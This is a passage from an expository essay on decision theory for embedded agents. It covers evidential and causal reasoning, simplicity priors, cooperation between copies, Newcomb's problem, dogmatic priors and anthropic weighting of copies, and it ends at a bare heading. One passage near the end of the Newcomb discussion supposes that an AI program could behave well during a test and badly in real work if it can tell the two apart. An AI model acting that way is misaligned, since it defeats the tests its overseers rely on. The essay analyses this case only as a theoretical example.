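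The agents need not disagree about actions they have already taken. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, let every embedded agent treat its past actions as evidence, and only the evidential agents extend this to actions they are still considering. A causal agent of this kind defects against its copy and then, having defected, expects the copy to have defected as well. (In the causal version that Meulemans and colleagues describe, the agent updates only on percepts.)

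Everitt and colleagues also find two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a sequence of choices. The agent can condition on its next action alone or on its whole future policy, and the policy may be much stronger evidence about a copy. The two versions agree when only one decision remains. Meulemans and colleagues use the version that conditions on the next action.

### The causal objection

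Causal theorists think the evidential calculation misuses the evidence. Everitt and colleagues summarise the common argument that an action under an agent's direct control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action doesn't cause. The other player's move is already fixed or is being made elsewhere, and the agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever that move is. This holds for every value of m, so a causal agent defects even when it is certain that it faces a copy.

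The evidential reply is that an action carries information if it is more likely in some possible states of the world than in others, whether or not it causes anything. In the example above, an agent that cooperates is more likely to be in the universe where players usually cooperate. An agent that ignores this calculates the payoff of cooperating using probabilities that it would reject as soon as it had cooperated. If the other player is a perfect copy, the two outcomes in which the players make different moves can't occur, but the causal argument still uses their payoffs.

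However, Everitt and colleagues also describe a case where evidential advice looks wrong. A parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and makes its hosts fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant, but people with the parasite are more likely to pet kittens, so petting is evidence of infection. Evidential decision theory recommends against petting the kitten, even though refusing would not cure an infection. The agent's relation to its copy has the same structure, since a common cause produces both the action and the thing the agent cares about.

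An evidential theorist can answer that the parasite influences the choice through an urge. Once the agent has noticed the urge, giving in to it reveals nothing more about infection. But a copy goes through the whole decision, including the last step, so the agent may know all its inclinations and still learn about its copy from what it finally chooses. This answer distinguishes the two cases only if the agent can observe the urge and cannot yet predict its own choice, which means it doesn't work for every version of the kitten problem.

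Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle about a reliable predictor. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents chose the causal answer and 21.3% chose the evidential one.

A preference for simple universes doesn't settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because both kinds of agent can use the prior it supplies. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential theory. It allows forms of cooperation that the causal theory rules out, and it fits current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The first reason appeals to good results and the second to convenience. A causal theorist could accept both without agreeing that an agent should favor an action because it is evidence of a good move by the other player.

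### When the prior matters

In the usual story about copies, an agent's prior weight on a copy doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, an AI agent receives conclusive proof that its opponent runs the same decision-making algorithm. The proof sets m to 1, whether the prior weight was one in a billion or 90%. Cooperation then depends on the proof and on evidential decision theory, and simplicity contributes only the nonzero starting weight.

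The prior matters when there is no proof. In the first round against an unknown player, m equals the prior weight, so the prior weight has to exceed 1/2. In later rounds, m also depends on the history of play. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated game with the same payoffs in which two identical agents don't know that they are identical. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation. Each gives prior weight a to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from a known distribution over deterministic policies.

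Let f be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would have produced the other player's moves so far. A copy would have produced them with certainty, since they match the agent's own. Bayes' rule therefore gives

m = a / (a + (1 − a)f)

This exceeds 1/2 when the prior weight a is greater than f/(1 + f), the threshold that Meulemans and colleagues derive. The threshold is 1/2 at the start, when f is 1, and falls as the record grows. The agent's next action is no evidence about whether the other agent is a copy, because the agent's own policy comes from the same distribution under both hypotheses.

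Suppose a is 0.1, and f is 0.6 after one round of mutual defection, then 0.4, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 after the next four. The weight on a copy, m, rises to 0.16, 0.22, 0.31, 0.43 and 0.53. After five rounds of defecting together, m is high enough that both agents cooperate in the sixth. They keep cooperating because f can only fall further. But if f levels off at 0.2, perhaps because a fifth of the distribution's weight is on a policy that always defects, m never rises above 0.36 and both agents defect forever.

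So the decision depends heavily on a. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a large value, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares the copy with one particular stranger, while 1 − a is the weight on all strangers together. The worked count guarantees the copy a share above 1/2 only if the repeat call takes less than one bit. The true share may be higher than the guarantee. If it isn't, and the call takes ten bits, the agent needs about ten bits of matching behaviour before it cooperates.

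### Actions the agent never takes

The prior also matters for actions the agent never takes. An agent that is certain it will defect can't condition on cooperating because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, the formula for the conditional probability divides zero by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call a grain of uncertainty, and note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

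That makes the calculation possible, but the answer then depends on very improbable universes. Suppose an agent gives 99.8% of its weight to a universe in which both players always defect. When the agent considers cooperating, this universe is ruled out, and its expectations depend on the remaining 0.2%. If three quarters of that remainder is on universes in which both players cooperate, and the rest is on universes in which the agent cooperates alone, the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.75. If the whole remainder is on the random universe, that probability is 0.5, and cooperating has an expected payoff of 1, the same as mutual defection. An agent that keeps defecting never makes the observation that would distinguish these priors.

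*Embedded Agency* describes a related problem for an agent that reasons by proof. The agent can take either five dollars or ten, and it looks for proofs of what each choice would lead to. If it proves that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, it takes the five and never tests that conclusion. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is then true in formal logic, where an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that an agent of this kind will find such a proof if it searches for long enough.

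### Whether learning leads to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues define the outcome they expect from learning as a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent must follow a policy that is a best response to its own beliefs, counting its action as evidence in the way described above. Its beliefs must also give every history the probability that history has when all the agents follow their policies. For actions with probability zero, the definition takes the limit of a sequence of beliefs that give those actions a small positive probability.

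Mutual cooperation in a single round can meet both conditions. Suppose each agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε, where ε shrinks to zero. An agent that conditions on its own defection expects the other to defect too, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both therefore cooperate, as each expected. If each agent instead assigns probability ε to defecting while the other cooperates, it expects 3 from defecting, and cooperation is no longer a best response. In the limit, both sets of beliefs assign probability 1 to mutual cooperation.

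The convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which the players see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. It requires their priors to have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. For any margin ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players' policies and beliefs form an approximate equilibrium for the rest of the game. The policies are exact best responses, and the probability each player assigns to any event is off by at most ε.

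The theorem allows cooperation but does not imply it. The two identical agents above converge to permanent cooperation if a is large enough and to permanent defection if a is too small, and both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria. If the agents believe that the players' moves are independent, the equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In a single prisoner's dilemma, this play is mutual defection.

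Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all agents evaluate untaken actions using the same distribution over the ways their policies might be related. Agents with the same beliefs converge to play close to an approximate version of it. This still doesn't single out cooperation, since every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a distribution in which the policies are unrelated.

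Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out even less outside repeated games with known payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies in any environment is such an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. It is enough for each agent to believe that any departure from its current policy would bring a terrible reward, as in the matching pennies example.

In this wider setting, cooperation doesn't require coupled beliefs either. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate, but gives some weight to an environment that repeats its action back to it. If that weight exceeds the limit of f/(1 + f), two such agents also end up cooperating. Each falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's, but nothing that happens while they cooperate contradicts this belief.

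## Environments written to fit one decision problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the box contains the $1,000,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer change the contents and the transparent box always adds $1,000.

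A philosopher can simply declare that an agent is in this situation. An agent with a simplicity prior needs a universe in which the situation occurs, and that universe needs a program. If the predictor works by running the agent's code, the program might be:

```
run LAWS with AGENT until time T
show AGENT the two boxes and the rules
guess = AGENT(history)
if guess is "one box": opaque = 1,000,000
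else:                  opaque = 0
choice = AGENT(history)
if choice is "one box": pay opaque
else:                   pay opaque + 1,000
resume LAWS
```

This environment is ad hoc because someone wrote it to pose one decision problem and put in the predictor, the copy and the payoffs by hand. The code assumes the agent's policy is deterministic, so both calls return the same answer.

### What the program's bits pay for

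In the worked count, the laws took 300 bits, the agent 1,000 and a repeat call 10. With invented figures for the other parts, the Newcomb program comes to 1,460 bits.

| Part of the program | Bits |
|---|---|
| Laws | 300 |
| Agent | 1,000 |
| Time at which the problem arises | 40 |
| Boxes and rules that the agent sees | 60 |
| Second call of the agent's code | 10 |
| Rule that fills the box and pays the agent | 50 |
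| Total | 1,460 |

Sharing code saves 990 bits on the second call but none on the time, the boxes or the payoff rule, which together take 150 bits and describe a single episode in the agent's life. Until time T, this program produces the same history as the 1,300-bit program for a world without the boxes, so no observation before then can reduce the plain world's advantage, a factor of 2¹⁶⁰.

The appearance of the boxes rules out the plain world, unless its laws would have produced them anyway. Any surviving hypothesis needs about 100 bits to put them there, but it doesn't need a predictor. If the opaque box is always empty, the program needs no second call, and its payoff rule might take 35 bits. The total would then be 1,435 bits, so this world would still outweigh the Newcomb world by 2²⁵, or about 34 million to one.

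Meulemans and colleagues prove that simplicity priors are coupled, but they call the universes in their proof "contrived" because they built the policies and environments around a common computational core. They then give a more general theorem about templates for policies and environments that use the same subroutines. If one can recover each subroutine from the behaviour of the whole, and there are infinitely many such universes, then some of them have as much functional similarity as one likes. The general theorem makes shared code seem less specific to one construction. But it covers only the link between policy and environment, and a decision problem also needs payoffs.

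### A world that runs one program twice

Suppose instead that a delivery company installs the same control program on all its vans, and the agent is one of these copies. Two vans share a loading bay. Clearing up after loading takes a van one minute, and a messy bay delays the other van by five. Each van saves a minute by leaving a mess, but both lose less time if both clear up than if neither does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma between copies.

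The program for this world also needs some extra text, such as a rule that every van runs the same software. But this rule also helps predict how the other vans brake, which roads they choose and what they do when a sensor fails. The payoffs follow from the same laws that make boxes get in the way everywhere else. The program doesn't have to specify when the dilemma happens, because it arises whenever two vans use the bay. Almost every bit that helps produce the decision problem also helps make predictions that the agent can check on an ordinary day.

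### The mirrored environment

An ad hoc environment has another weakness, which would remain even if its description were very short. We can change one line of the Newcomb program:

```
Newcomb: if guess is "one box":    opaque = 1,000,000
Mirror:  if guess is "both boxes": opaque = 1,000,000
```

In the mirrored world, the predictor rewards agents who take both boxes. The two programs have nearly the same length and contain the same copy of the agent. If they have equal weight, and the agent's choice is no evidence about which world it is in, the payoffs are:

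| Choice | Newcomb world | Mirrored world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

The predictor's influence cancels out and only the visible $1,000 remains, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. A preference for worlds with copies of the agent can't change this, since both worlds contain a copy.

One-boxing becomes better once the Newcomb world has more than 50.05% of the pair's weight. A world whose program is one bit shorter than the other's has two thirds of that weight, so a single bit is enough to decide which action is better. That bit might depend only on which action has the shorter name in the programming language. As the earlier comparison of second agents showed, differences this small deserve little trust.

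The agent could reasonably reply that it has read the rules, and that the mirrored world would make them false. If the agent has found that notices are usually true, a false one is an exception that takes extra bits to describe. That is a good reason to favour the Newcomb world, but it comes from the agent's experience with notices.

The loading bay example doesn't have this problem. In its mirrored version, a mess would speed up the other van, which contradicts everything the agent has seen of boxes and vans. The mirrored hypothesis can fit those observations only if it confines the reversal to one future occasion. If specifying that occasion takes 40 bits, the hypothesis's prior probability falls by a factor of 2⁴⁰.

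Sometimes two hypotheses fit all the evidence but differ greatly in length. *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a predictor that runs on a physical computer and compares two models of its situation. In one, the predictor's outputs go onto a wire and physical law governs everything else. In the other, physical law governs the wire too, and the outputs are not used. Both models predict the inputs perfectly, but the second is about 10,000 bits shorter, and under it no action makes any difference. In this case, a preference for shorter hypotheses determines whether the predictor treats its actions as having effects, and no observation can correct the choice.

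### Choosing a machine that favours one problem

The invariance theorem is the general form of the earlier point about translators between machines. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant doesn't depend on x, but it can be arbitrarily large. Let U be the machine behind the table above, and let V be a machine that runs the Newcomb program if the first bit of its input is 1 and passes the rest of the input to U if the first bit is 0. V is universal because it can run any program for U by adding one bit. On V, the Newcomb universe has a one-bit description and therefore half the prior weight. A similar machine gives the one-bit description to the mirrored universe instead. An evidential agent takes one box if it uses V and both boxes if it uses the other machine.

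The theorem holds for all of these machines. The constant between U and V is about 1,460, because a translator written for U has to contain the Newcomb program.

For prediction, a poor choice of machine does limited harm. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that changing the machine changes the bound on a Solomonoff predictor's errors by only a constant if the sequence is deterministic and computable. They show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took.

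One construction extends the mirrored environment to all possible action swaps, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program, one per step, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two actions at that step before passing them on. Every environment then has 2ᵐ versions of equal weight, one for each pattern of swaps. Averaged over these versions, the percepts don't depend on the actions, so every policy has the same expected reward.

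Another construction, the dogmatic prior, makes the agent follow any computable policy one likes, through the same kind of belief that kept the matching pennies players in their routines. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and let ν be an environment that imitates ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first departure from the policy, ν gives zero reward forever. The new mixture is

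½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so the agent never learns which of them is right. The weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% if ε is 0.01. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than 0.01. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

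Meulemans and colleagues prove a related result for embedded agents. For any fixed number of planning steps, there are a reference machine and a computable environment for which the agent fails to converge to a best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth throughout.

Leike and Hutter consider ruling out unnatural machines by requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one, but this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The requirement also doesn't exclude all dogmatic machines. By their bounds, translating from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one takes about −log₂ ε bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, ε and the enforced policy, so it may be quite short if the policy is as simple as "always defect". Markus Müller had earlier tried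 to find natural machines by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

Leike and Hutter also suggest adding exploration, so that the agent tries actions that look bad under its prior. This may correct a false belief about a repeated game, although the agent may have to take actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. Exploration can't help when the boxes appear only once.

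One participant in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* concluded that a universal prior isn't good enough for making decisions, and that one has to work out which prior is correct. In practice, a programming language designed without Newcomb's problem in mind won't contain a short name for it, so the large gaps in the bit counts are fairly safe. The result for the mirrored pair isn't safe, because a one-bit difference can reverse the decision, and such a difference can arise without anyone designing a machine to produce it.

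### Whether more data removes the dependence

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) examines the usual replies to two complaints about the universal prior. One complaint is that the prior depends on the choice of programming language. After ten zeros, a predictor using an ordinary language expects another zero, but in some universal languages "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "all zeros". Defenders reply that any two universal priors almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. The other complaint is that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders reply that computable approximations exist.

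Neth uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to argue that one can't rely on both replies at once. For any computable prior, a program can generate a sequence in which the prior gives each bit a probability of at most one half, given the bits before it. The prior then gives the whole sequence a probability of zero, although the sequence is computable. Two approximations can differ in which computable sequences they give a probability of zero. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, and at least one of the approximations must give some positive probability to the two ending in maximal disagreement.

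A referee objected that approximations may be only tools for reporting an agent's real probabilities, which are incomputable. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that any physical agent can have an incomputable prior. The oracles that allow an ideal agent to be among its own hypotheses are also incomputable, so relying on them preserves convergence but is not practical.

Convergence comes too late to help with the Newcomb program anyway. Neth notes that it does not remove short-run differences, and an agent that faces the boxes only once must choose before it gets more data.

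*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. It attributes the case for simplicity in machine learning to practical concerns about computation and generalisation. If that is right, even the large differences in description length are not evidence about which world the agent is in.

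### Copies found by proof

The Newcomb program calls the agent by name, but a copy of the agent in a natural world isn't labeled as one. Everitt and colleagues point out that two runs of the same source code are logically linked, but they leave this link out of their causal graphs because it isn't causal.

Modal agents, named after the modal logic of provability, use this logical link directly. In one version, the agent has a prior over programs that represent whole universes. For each action, it searches for a proof that the action guarantees at least a certain expected utility, then takes the action with the highest guarantee it finds within a time limit. Nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the program. If it can prove that another part of the program always gives the same output as its own code, it treats that part as a copy.

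For the Newcomb program, a short proof shows that if the agent's code returns "one box", the guess is "one box" and the payoff is $1,000,000. For the mirrored program, an equally short proof shows that the payoff is zero. The agent still needs weights for the two programs, which the proofs don't provide. In a world that consists of simple laws, the proof might have to follow the physics to the place where a copy of the agent arises. The method is therefore easiest to apply to the ad hoc programs whose prior weight is hardest to defend.

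Near-copies are even harder to handle than exact copies. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself but much less over agents that are merely similar.

### If the problem is stipulated

A decision theorist may answer that the prior weight of Newcomb's problem is irrelevant, because the problem stipulates that the agent knows the setup. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states that the agent knows all aspects of the scenario. Everitt and colleagues also give their agents an accurate model of the environment, because they want to study failures of planning rather than modelling.

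Their version of Newcomb's problem contains no copy of the agent. The opaque box is full or empty with equal probability. If it is full, the agent takes one box with probability 1 − ε, and if it is empty, the agent takes both with probability 1 − ε. By Bayes' rule, if the agent takes one box, the probability that the opaque box is full is 1 − ε. The model includes the correlation as a number, so it doesn't need a predictor that runs the agent's code.

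Whether the predictor in a model of Newcomb's problem runs the agent's code or is only correlated with the agent's choice can affect what a causal agent does. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses the view that such an agent should be unsure whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's winnings. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so the agent takes one box. This reasoning is straightforward when the predictor runs the agent's code. It is more controversial when the model contains only a correlation, although the paper considers extending it to predictors that simulate nothing.

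Stipulating the agent's beliefs is a sound way to defend Newcomb's problem as a test of what each theory recommends given those beliefs, but it gives up the argument from simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues show how to stipulate a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins by choosing a universal prior with almost all its weight on universes where both players have the same policy. Such a prior exists, but it favours twins because it was chosen to do so, not because a repeat call is short.

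### Judging theories over many problems

Another defence is that we should compare theories over a whole class of fair problems rather than on any single one. We can call a problem fair if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but an environment that pays a million to anyone who believes in causal decision theory is not.

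But the mirrored problem is also fair, so including both brings back the cancellation. In their proof about Pareto optimality, Leike and Hutter take any policy and a supposedly better rival, and construct an environment that leads to a situation in which the two act differently. From then on, the first policy gets full reward and the rival gets nothing. Hence no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Rewards in these environments depend only on actions, so fairness doesn't exclude them.

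The class therefore needs weights. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) score an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. They want tests that reward using Occam's razor on average, even if the razor fails in some cases. But Leike and Hutter show that the score depends on the reference machine used to measure simplicity. For any margin, there is a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores within that margin of the maximum.

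Everitt and colleagues compare decision theories on a short list of problems and judge each theory by whether an agent following it wins. Causal decision theory does worse on the Newcomb problems, and evidential decision theory does worse on the problems with the parasite and the kitten. The researchers conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Choosing one over the other would require deciding how much each kind of problem counts, which is again the question of prior weight.

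### Evidence that the predictor works

A low prior weight matters little if the evidence is strong. Suppose the agent faces the boxes many times, sometimes takes one and sometimes both, and sees what was in the opaque box after each choice. The main rival is a 1,435-bit world that fills the box by tossing a coin. Each correct prediction doubles the Newcomb world's weight relative to this rival, so the two are level after 25 rounds, and the Newcomb world is ahead by about 1,000 to one after 35. The first round refutes the mirrored world. A version of the Newcomb world in which the predictor reverses its rule next time still fits the evidence, but it needs extra bits to specify the exception.

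This is a good answer to both the low prior and the symmetry. It is a weaker defence of the copy. Consider a world in which a hidden mechanism fills the box after the agent has chosen:

```
if choice is "one box": opaque = 1,000,000
```

This program produces the same percepts in every round without the second call. It is 1,450 bits long, ten bits shorter than the Newcomb program, so it stays about 1,000 times as probable however long the record becomes. In such a world the choice causes the contents, and both decision theories recommend taking one box.

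The agent needs a different kind of observation to favor the predictor over the mechanism. For instance, a witness might look into the box before each choice and write down what is there. The mechanism would then have to alter the witness's notes too, which takes more text to describe. Watching the predictor succeed with other people would also help, because a rule that covers everyone accounts for many observations. The environment would then no longer be ad hoc, since its predictor would explain much more than one decision.

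### Natural versions of the problem

Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with Newcomb's structure are fairly common. Employers predict whether employees will be trustworthy, parents predict their children's intentions, and spouses predict each other's faithfulness. These predictions are far from perfect, but they don't have to be good. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, an evidential agent takes one box when

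1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

which holds when p is above 0.5005.

Near-perfect prediction of people may be impossible. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) treats as an unsolved scientific question whether quantum mechanics limits how well anything could scan, copy and predict a human brain. The answer hardly affects an employer who only needs to predict slightly better than chance.

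Natural predictors of this kind avoid the objections to the ad hoc program, since ordinary facts about people produce both the prediction and the payoff. But an employer who judges an applicant's character relies on signs such as past conduct rather than running the applicant's decision procedure. The applicant usually knows about these signs too. Once the applicant takes them into account, the final choice may give little further evidence of what the employer predicted, as with the urge in the kitten problem.

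Software provides a closer match. Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor may have access to an AI's source code. Suppose a company tests a program on a sample task and gives it valuable work only if it behaves well. During the real work, the program could gain a little by behaving badly. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code, and every part of it has an ordinary explanation. Companies test software because tests are informative, and a company that did the reverse and gave work only to programs that failed would soon go out of business.

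The match is exact only if the program receives the same inputs in the test as in the real task. If it can tell the two apart, a single policy can behave well in one and badly in the other, so its choice in the real task is much weaker evidence of how it behaved in the test.

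## The cost of locating the agent among its copies

If a company tests a program with the same inputs it would get in the real task, an outside observer can tell the test from the real run, but an agent inside either run can't. How much weight should the agent give to being each of its copies? And do the bits needed to specify one copy cancel the bits saved by having copies?

Whether we need extra bits to locate the agent among its copies depends on what we require to be simple. If it is only the physical world seen from outside, a world with a thousand copies is a single hypothesis, and we use no bits to specify which copy is the agent. If it is that world plus the agent's place in it, each copy is a separate hypothesis with its own weight. If it is only the agent's own stream of experience, whatever produces it, copies that have perceived and done the same things are one hypothesis, because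 their streams are the same string.

An agent can't predict its own observations from weights on worlds alone. If half its copies are about to see a red light and half a green one, the agent can know every fact about the world and still not know which colour to expect.

### Paying for the place

Wei Dai proposed a rule for the second case on a mailing list in the late 1990s, though he no longer accepts it. The rule is known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". It extends the universal prior from worlds to pairs of a world and a place. If W is the number of bits that describe the world and P the number that pick out the place, then

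weight = 2⁻ᵂ × 2⁻ᴾ

Here P is the length of the shortest program that finds the agent in the world and reads off its experience.

Suppose a world contains 2²⁰ copies of the agent, about a million, and all are equally easy to find. Naming one of them takes 20 bits, so each copy has a weight of 2⁻ᵂ × 2⁻²⁰. Together they have a weight of

2²⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁻ᵂ = 2⁻ᵂ

which is what a single copy would have if it cost nothing to find. With twice as many copies, each address would be one bit longer and the total would stay the same. The earlier bound on the sum of 2⁻ᴷ turns this into a ceiling: the places in a world can't have more weight together than the world itself.

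An agent's copies can together have less weight than the world that contains them. If an address can point anywhere in the world and only one place in 2³⁰ holds a copy, the copies together get 2⁻³⁰ of the world's weight. Their total weight therefore depends on the share of addresses that lead to a copy, rather than on the number of copies.

When simple laws produce the copies, the program can leave out the agent's code, but it must include the address of a copy. If agents arise only when chance assembles their 1,000 bits of code, about one place in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ holds one, so the address takes about 1,000 bits, as many as the program saved by leaving out the code. Searching for the agent by description doesn't save bits either, because the program must then contain the description. Simple laws save bits only if they make this kind of agent much more common than chance would, as evolution presumably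 does.

### Multiplying by the number of observers

A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, multiplies a world's weight by the number of observers in it who could be the agent. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a machine makes one copy of the agent or three. Over many tosses, three quarters of all copies come from tosses that produced three. If every copy assigns a probability of 3/4 to having come from such a toss, their beliefs match this frequency.

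Whether the location rule also gives 3/4 depends on how addresses work. If an address is a room number that is valid after either outcome, three rooms contain a copy after one outcome and only one does after the other, so the probability of the outcome with three copies is 3/4. If the address is an instruction to pick one of the existing copies at random, both outcomes keep their full weight and the probability is 1/2.

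The choice of rule can determine whether an agent cooperates. In a lonely world, one instance of the agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. In a crowded world, 2²⁰ instances play the same game against one another in pairs. The crowded world takes 5 more bits to describe, and its copies are equally easy to find. With the payoffs used earlier, an evidential agent cooperates if the weight m it puts on playing a copy is above 1/2.

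| Rule | Crowded world's weight relative to lonely world's | m |
|---|---|---|
| Location cost | 1/32 | 0.03 |
| Number of observers | 2²⁰/32 = 32,768 | 0.99997 |

The agent defects under the first rule and cooperates under the second.

The usual objection to favoring theories with more observers comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories that fit the data equally well. A presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because one theory implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times as probable. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, regard this as absurd, since anyone could then raise a hypothesis's prior by adding the assumption that it produces a colossal number of observers.

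A simplicity prior makes the problem worse. The number 10¹⁰⁰ might take 30 bits to write down, which lowers a world's weight by a factor of 2³⁰, but having that many observers would raise it by a factor of about 2³³². A slightly longer program can specify a vastly larger number, so the weights have no finite total and we can't turn them into probabilities. The location rule prevents this by capping each world's weight.

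### Places that are easier to find than others

Copies are rarely equally easy to find. One may be next to a landmark, and another in the middle of a featureless plain. The location rule then assigns a different probability to the agent being each one, even if the copies have identical experiences.

Suppose four copies wake in identical rooms whose addresses take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The location rule tells each copy to assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to being in those rooms. Someone offers each copy a bet that pays $3 if it is in the first room and loses $2 if it isn't. The bet has an expected gain of $0.50, so all four accept. One wins $3 and three lose $2 each, so the group loses $3 every time.

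An agent in the fourth room has no clear reason to be so confident that it is somewhere else. The four copies are equally real, and nothing in their heads corresponds to the length of an address. A different reference machine could give the short address to another room.

A defender can reply that some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite world. Infinitely many copies can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. Addresses of different lengths avoid this problem by giving very little weight to copies with very long addresses. But this doesn't explain why four copies in four rooms should have unequal probabilities. The differences can be large even in ordinary cases, because each extra bit in a copy's address halves its weight.

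Some supporters interpret the weights as how much the agent cares about each copy, rather than as probabilities. Then no copy is wrong about where it is. But the agent would have to care eight times as much about one copy as about another whose address is three bits longer, which also looks arbitrary.

We also don't know which way of locating an agent is shortest. If addresses pick out atoms, a copy running on a computer with wires twice as thick gets about twice the weight, because twice as many addresses lead to it, but if they pick out computations, the thickness makes no difference. The shortest program might not describe the world and the agent's location separately. In toy examples we can choose the addresses, but for a real agent the rule gives few definite answers.

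### A theory of everything that includes the observer

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, applies the same cost to theories in physics. He defines a complete theory as a program that generates the world and a second program that extracts one observer's observations from it. Among the complete theories that reproduce everything the observer has seen, he selects the one whose two programs are shortest in total.

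He illustrates why the second program matters with the string 11011100101..., which lists the positive whole numbers in binary, one after another. A very short program generates this string, and it contains every finite binary string, including a complete digital record of our world if that record is finite. But the program is useless as a theory of everything, because specifying where the record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself.

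Locating ourselves in the world that physics describes takes far fewer bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. For comparison, he guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits.

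These numbers are why astronomers could reasonably move the observer out of the centre. A model with the Sun in the middle needs extra bits to specify which planet we are on and to convert its predictions into what we see from there. It is still the better theory if its description of the planets' motions saves more bits than these additions require. The same comparison applies to a theory of a world with many copies of an agent. Such a theory can need many bits to specify which copy is the agent and still be better if its laws are simple enough, but the number of copies doesn't count in its favour.

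Hutter also derives Occam's razor from an assumption about where we are. Suppose every computable world exists, and we are equally likely to be in the world generated by any program of up to L bits. A program of l bits that fits our observations has about 2ᴸ⁻ˡ padded versions within the limit, because adding unused bits at the end doesn't change what it does. If L is 100, a 40-bit program has about 2⁶⁰ versions and a 50-bit program about 2⁵⁰, so we are about 1,000 times as likely to be in the world of the shorter program. A theorem shows that there aren't many more equivalent programs than these, so the length of the shortest program approximately determines the probability.

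The assumption treats all programs alike, and most of them are long, yet it favors the simple world. This is because the padded versions of that world's program all generate the same world, and each version is counted separately. If we counted each distinct world once, the advantage would disappear. The derivation therefore justifies Occam's razor only for someone who already accepts that programs are the right things to count.

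Hutter's proof also assumes, for simplicity, that observers see their entire world, so programs don't need to specify an observer's location. If we applied the same count to programs that include the location, we would get the location rule, which weights copies unequally.

### Programs with the same output

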